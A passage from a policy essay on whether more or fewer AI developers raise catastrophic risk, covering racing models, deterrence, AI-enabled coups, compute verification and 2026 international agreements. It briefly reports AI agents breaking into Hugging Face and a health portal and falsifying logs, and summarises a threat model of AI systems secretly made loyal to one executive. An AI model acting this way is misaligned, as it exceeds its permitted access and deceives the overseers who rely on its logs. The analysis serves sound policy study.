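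Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when *µ* is small, a weak team can win by cutting precautions.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose complete safety, the weaker one could win by cutting its own safety below 0.8. The stronger team would then cut its safety too, and they would keep undercutting each other until the stronger team's safety reached 0.4. To win at that point, the weaker team would have to cut its safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets its rival win, it has a 40 per cent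 chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is at least as good. So the weaker team stops, and the stronger one wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its margin over the second-best team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If three more teams join, with capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, only the team at 0.8 matters, because it halves the leader's margin. The leader's safety then falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. On average, the leader's margin is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five.

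The risk also depends on what the teams know. The figures in the table come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set at 0.5 and the results averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 5 | Five teams, *µ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
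| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. With enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *µ* exceeds about 3.8.

The bottom row is the closest to today's race, because companies can test one another's products, although they hide their unreleased models. So extra builders probably raise the risk, but each one adds less than the one before. With *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five adds about 25 percentage points to the risk, while a seventh team adds only 3 or 4. If a coalition of middle powers joined the six developers that were at the top in July, the race would become only slightly more dangerous, unless the coalition's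 arrival also made the others more hostile.

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, President Trump said in September that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," using his preferred term for AI, and added that there would probably be no second place. A government that believes this has an enmity close to 1. At that level, even two teams face a 67 per cent risk when *µ* = 1, the same as five teams with an enmity of 0.5.

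### What the model leaves out

These percentages show how the factors interact and aren't forecasts. The race in the model happens only once, whereas real developers earn money from each release and can lose customers if someone exposes their carelessness. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds both features. In each round, teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and careless teams earn nothing if they are caught.

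Suppose a careful team and a careless team compete for $6 million a round, precautions cost $500,000, and the careless team works twice as fast. The careful team earns more than the careless one once the careless team's chance of being caught passes 31 per cent. Inspections can therefore make safety profitable without changing the number of competitors.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. Many real accidents would mostly harm outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that an AI agent shut down by mistake. Developers have less reason to prevent such accidents.

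Competitors can also slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and either can pause. They race when the danger of disaster is low, but a higher danger favours holding back until safety work catches up. Ignorance made everyone safer in the 2013 model, but here hidden capabilities make joint restraint harder to sustain, according to the summary of this research in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

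Whether a developer is careful can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each developer is either always careful or always careless. When the risk of ruin from carelessness is below about 52 per cent, both are careless, and when it is above 92 per cent, both are careful. In between, each does best by matching the other. An agreement could be very useful there, because a developer would be careful if it trusted its rival to be careful too.

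In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that AI development needed to slow, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea, and Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. If one company refuses to slow down in a close race, the others can't slow down much without losing to it.

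Finally, the racing model leaves out groups that copy existing AI. A group that downloads an open-weight model doesn't threaten the leader's position, so it gives the leader no reason to cut precautions. But a developer that distills the leader's model narrows the leader's margin, which does give the leader a reason to cut them. This adds to the danger of racing, and to the danger of misuse if the developer publishes its weights.

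### Deterring a holder

A threat deters a group from attacking only if the group expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose a group could make $10 million from an attack and would lose $100 million if it were caught. The threat works only if the group thinks its chance of getting caught is more than one in ten. When only two companies have a model that can carry out the attack, investigators can start with those companies' customer records, but once the weights are public, they have no comparable record of who uses the model.

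Some intrusions may have no human attacker. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face this summer and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A government that found such an agent in a military network might think another state had sent it. Threats of retaliation can't deter accidents like these, and a government that had made such threats could be led to retaliate for an accident.

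Holders with little to lose are harder to deter, even when everyone knows who they are. North Korea's leaders want to survive, so the prospect of war restrains them, but more sanctions would hardly affect them. Threats may not work at all on a group that is willing to die, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep dangerous tools from such groups.

If a customer used an AI company's model to shut down a port in another country, the victim country could ask the company's host government to investigate. If the host refused, the victim would have to accept the damage or confront a government that may have known nothing about the attack. The company itself is easier to punish, because it usually has customers, staff and bank accounts abroad. A large market such as the European Union can fine it or shut it out, but a small country can't do much alone.

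Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said in November that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Such liability would also cover accidents, which threats of retaliation can't prevent.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, which would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. Nuclear-armed submarines deter an attack because enemies can't find them, and better sensors might change that. If many states and companies had such AI, the first to find the submarines might have no nuclear weapons but could sell the method to a state that has them. None of the senior national security figures Pruet and colleagues interviewed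 was confident of predicting how AI would change security.

### The danger of too few holders

Having fewer holders is not necessarily safer. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), explains how a single holder could seize a country using AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A head of state might openly have military robots put the leader's commands above the law. A company's chief executive might secretly tell AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty to the next, until an army had bought systems loyal to him.

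A small group could also keep the strongest AI for itself. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an AI that matched human experts, if the AI used computation as efficiently as the brain. Those copies could plan a coup, design weapons for it or hack an army's existing robots. The group might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

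Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is much higher if only one project develops frontier AI, but still serious if several do. They advise governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams to prevent a race. This conflicts with Davidson and colleagues' advice because a merger would end the race by creating a single project.

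A few holders may be enough to check one another. If each rival independently had an even chance of exposing or stopping a coup, one rival would stop half of all attempts, three would stop seven in eight, and ten more than 99.9 per cent. Most of the protection comes from the first few rivals, while the risk of misuse keeps growing as thousands of people get copies. The case for several holders is therefore a poor argument for publishing a model's weights. Companies could instead give legislatures, courts and independent auditors access to their strongest systems.

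The rivals would have to be independent, though. American developers can watch one another, but they are all subject to the US government, which in June had one of them withdraw two models and another restrict a launch. A frontier laboratory in Europe or Japan would be a better check on an American president than another one in California.

More holders would also put the tools for a coup in more places. A president in a country with weak courts could buy AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing, and would no longer need many human supporters. A rival AI holder abroad wouldn't help that country's citizens unless it chose to intervene. The companies that sold the AI might help them more by building in limits on how customers could use it.

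### Companies that make decisions for governments

In 2022, Elon Musk left Ukraine's sea drones without a Starlink connection, a private decision that overrode a government's military plan. The Pentagon later agreed to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which brought at least part of the service under a government contract.

AI companies now make similar decisions. Anthropic, for example, chose which foreign organisations could be first to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in encryption that states rely on and decided whom to tell. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November that power was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

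Companies also take part in diplomacy. At the United Nations in September, Amodei suggested ways the Security Council could work on AI safety, including an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. Less than a week later, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

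A company has this freedom only while its own government allows it. US officials did not overrule Musk in 2022, but they overruled Anthropic within 90 minutes this June. A small state faces two separate risks, since either the company or its government can withdraw a service the other wants to provide.

### Counting chips and counting copies

Inspectors can check whether a few builders follow rules because frontier training needs so much hardware. To repeat Grok 4's training run in 90 days, a developer would need about 250,000 H100 chips, slightly more than SpaceXAI has in Colossus 1. The world's stock of AI compute would make fewer than 70 clusters of that size. Running a model can take far fewer chips. For example, 64 chips are enough to run Kimi K3, and the same stock would make about 267,000 clusters of that size.

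MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows more time to find smaller computing clusters, which take more work to locate. Authorities would have to find every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and every one above 100 within 100 days. They would then have about two years to find those with between 16 and 100. In the first days, inspectors would also visit places that use unusual amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to check for hidden data centres.

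Inspectors could check compliance with AI rules using methods borrowed from nuclear inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building plans for hidden rooms, installing cameras, using infrared satellite images and following chips from one owner to the next. Inspectors would also look for implausible explanations, such as a big AI company's claim that it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

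Finding a cluster doesn't reveal what it is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a declared cluster, so that inspectors can later check the owner's account of what the cluster was used for. The method doesn't cover undeclared clusters, so inspectors would still have to search for those.

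Counting chips may become less reliable even for detecting developers who train their own models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would let inspectors ignore data centres too small for a large training run, but warns that developers are getting better at combining small, distant clusters. A government could then spread a forbidden run over many sites that each looked harmless. Chip records and whistleblowers would still work, so they are a useful supplement to satellites.

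None of this can track copied weights, because a file has no serial number that survives copying. A single server with eight chips, below even MIRI's limit of 16, can run a weaker but still capable open model. If inspectors did find the server, they would see an ordinary machine that can be used both to translate letters and to plan a break-in. To know which it was being used for, they would have to monitor everything that everyone does with AI.

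Rules about dangerous model weights therefore have to take effect before the weights are published or stolen, through testing, release decisions and security. After that, governments can still regulate hosting companies and the materials for weapons, but no agreement between developers can bind someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Who is inside the rules

States and companies have begun or proposed several arrangements since September, with very different members.

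| Arrangement | Who is inside | What it asks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic call, September | 32 states and the European Commission by late November | Mandatory tests, and a possible institution to verify standards | No agreed thresholds |
| White House accord, September | President Trump and six American companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards | No common auditor or method of testing |
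| US–China channel, September | The two governments | Warnings about serious AI incidents | No agreed trigger for a warning, and no other members |
| Paris Call, November | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November | Independent tests, incident reports and ways to halt models | No timetable or penalties |
| UN framework, proposed in November | Open to all UN members | Compatible national rules and independent oversight | No known support from Washington or Beijing |

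Norway and Finland started the first of these. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses dangerous thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the first signatories, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The call had wide support, but it lacked the United States and China, the two governments with authority over frontier developers.

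The Paris Call avoids this problem by including companies. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the text and took part in the meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Others have signed since. The American Treasury secretary attended, but according to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories.

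Signatory developers promise to disclose known risks, create ways to interrupt their models and let qualified outsiders test them, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also publish test results that aren't sensitive in a shared public collection. This could help a small state that can't test models itself, if developers publish enough detail.

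The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron has since said that companies should have to accept the principles before they can enter a market. This would give companies a financial reason to comply, but a large market such as the EU would have to impose it. An American company might also have to choose between a promise made in Paris and an order from Washington. Anthropic obeyed an order from Washington in June.

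Guterres wants a framework with the widest membership. On 23 November, he asked states to develop it within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that it would help countries compare safety tests, share lessons from serious incidents and test AI in local conditions. The UN's technology envoy says it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. States could therefore join more easily, but they would not have to obey it.

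An agreement between the United States and China would have the fewest members and could do the most. The two governments have authority over all the leading builders, and Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their best weights. Together, they could slow the race and limit the supply of new models to copy. They couldn't recall existing copies, and every other country would have to live with their decisions.

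So far the United States and China have agreed to much less. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue for November. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for warning each other. By 17 November they hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

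Trump also ruled out slowing down, saying that the United States led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He sees that lead as a reason to keep going, though in the 2013 race model it would let the front-runner take more precautions at little risk of losing.

### What small states can contribute

A **host** can let inspectors into data centres, check chips against import records and measure each site's power use. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Nordic call, is building a huge campus for mostly American companies. Opening the campus to international inspectors would do more for verification than signing the call did. The US government and the companies using it would probably have to agree, and they would worry about spies.

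Suppliers can help inspectors estimate how many chips exist. The Netherlands, which also signed the call, is home to ASML, whose sales records show how many of the most advanced chipmaking machines each customer has. South Korean memory makers know how much of their product goes into AI chips. Inspectors could compare these records with the declared chips to see whether a large number is missing. This works for new chips but is less useful for the millions already in use.

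A small country that refused to join an international agreement could undermine a ban on publishing weights more easily than a ban on frontier training. To train a frontier model, it would still need hundreds of thousands of chips, which suppliers could refuse to sell. But a single website there could distribute weights to the whole world. Any agreement on publication would therefore need far more members than an agreement on training.

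Small states can also refuse to buy AI systems they can't switch off. Mottley wants the right to switch off any AI system Barbados buys to be a condition of purchase. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on this, but the EU and the other signatories of the Nordic call could do so together. They could start with systems for hospitals, banks and power grids, where a switch would be most useful. A switch would stop only the buyer's own system, not an attacker's.

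Many poor countries would first need people who can respond to an incident. High-income countries have a total of 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN envoy cited before the Barbados summit. Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI skills and capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration named no donors. Without such help, these countries might receive a warning about a dangerous AI agent and have nobody to act on it.

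### What would favour fewer holders or more

AISI expects open models with hacking skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's in 2027, and their release will test how dangerous many holders are. If serious break-ins then rise sharply even among organisations that fix flaws within days, governments will have a much stronger case for restricting weights. If most of the damage falls on organisations that take months, paying for better defences would probably help more than restrictions. A biological attack that depended on help from an open model would favour restriction much more strongly, because better defences could take years.

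Testing records could show whether having more builders makes racing worse. Six companies promised in the White House accord to hire auditors, who could publish how long each company tested a model and which known problems it left unfixed. If companies cut testing short whenever a rival caught up, that would suggest that having fewer builders is safer. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model while competitors were close behind is evidence that companies don't always respond this way, but it is only one case.

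Some developments would strengthen the case for having more holders. One company's lead might grow from months to more than a year, or its executives might keep their strongest model for their own use. An army might come to depend on a single supplier, or a government might merge its country's laboratories into one project. Each would make a coup harder to stop and give allied governments good reason to fund an independent laboratory, even though that would intensify the race to develop AI.

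Inspections could make a small number of holders easier for other countries to accept. If the United States and China let outside inspectors into their largest data centres and shared the results, other countries would have less need for a frontier model of their own. Those countries would still have to trust what the two governments said was happening inside if the governments shared warnings only with each other.
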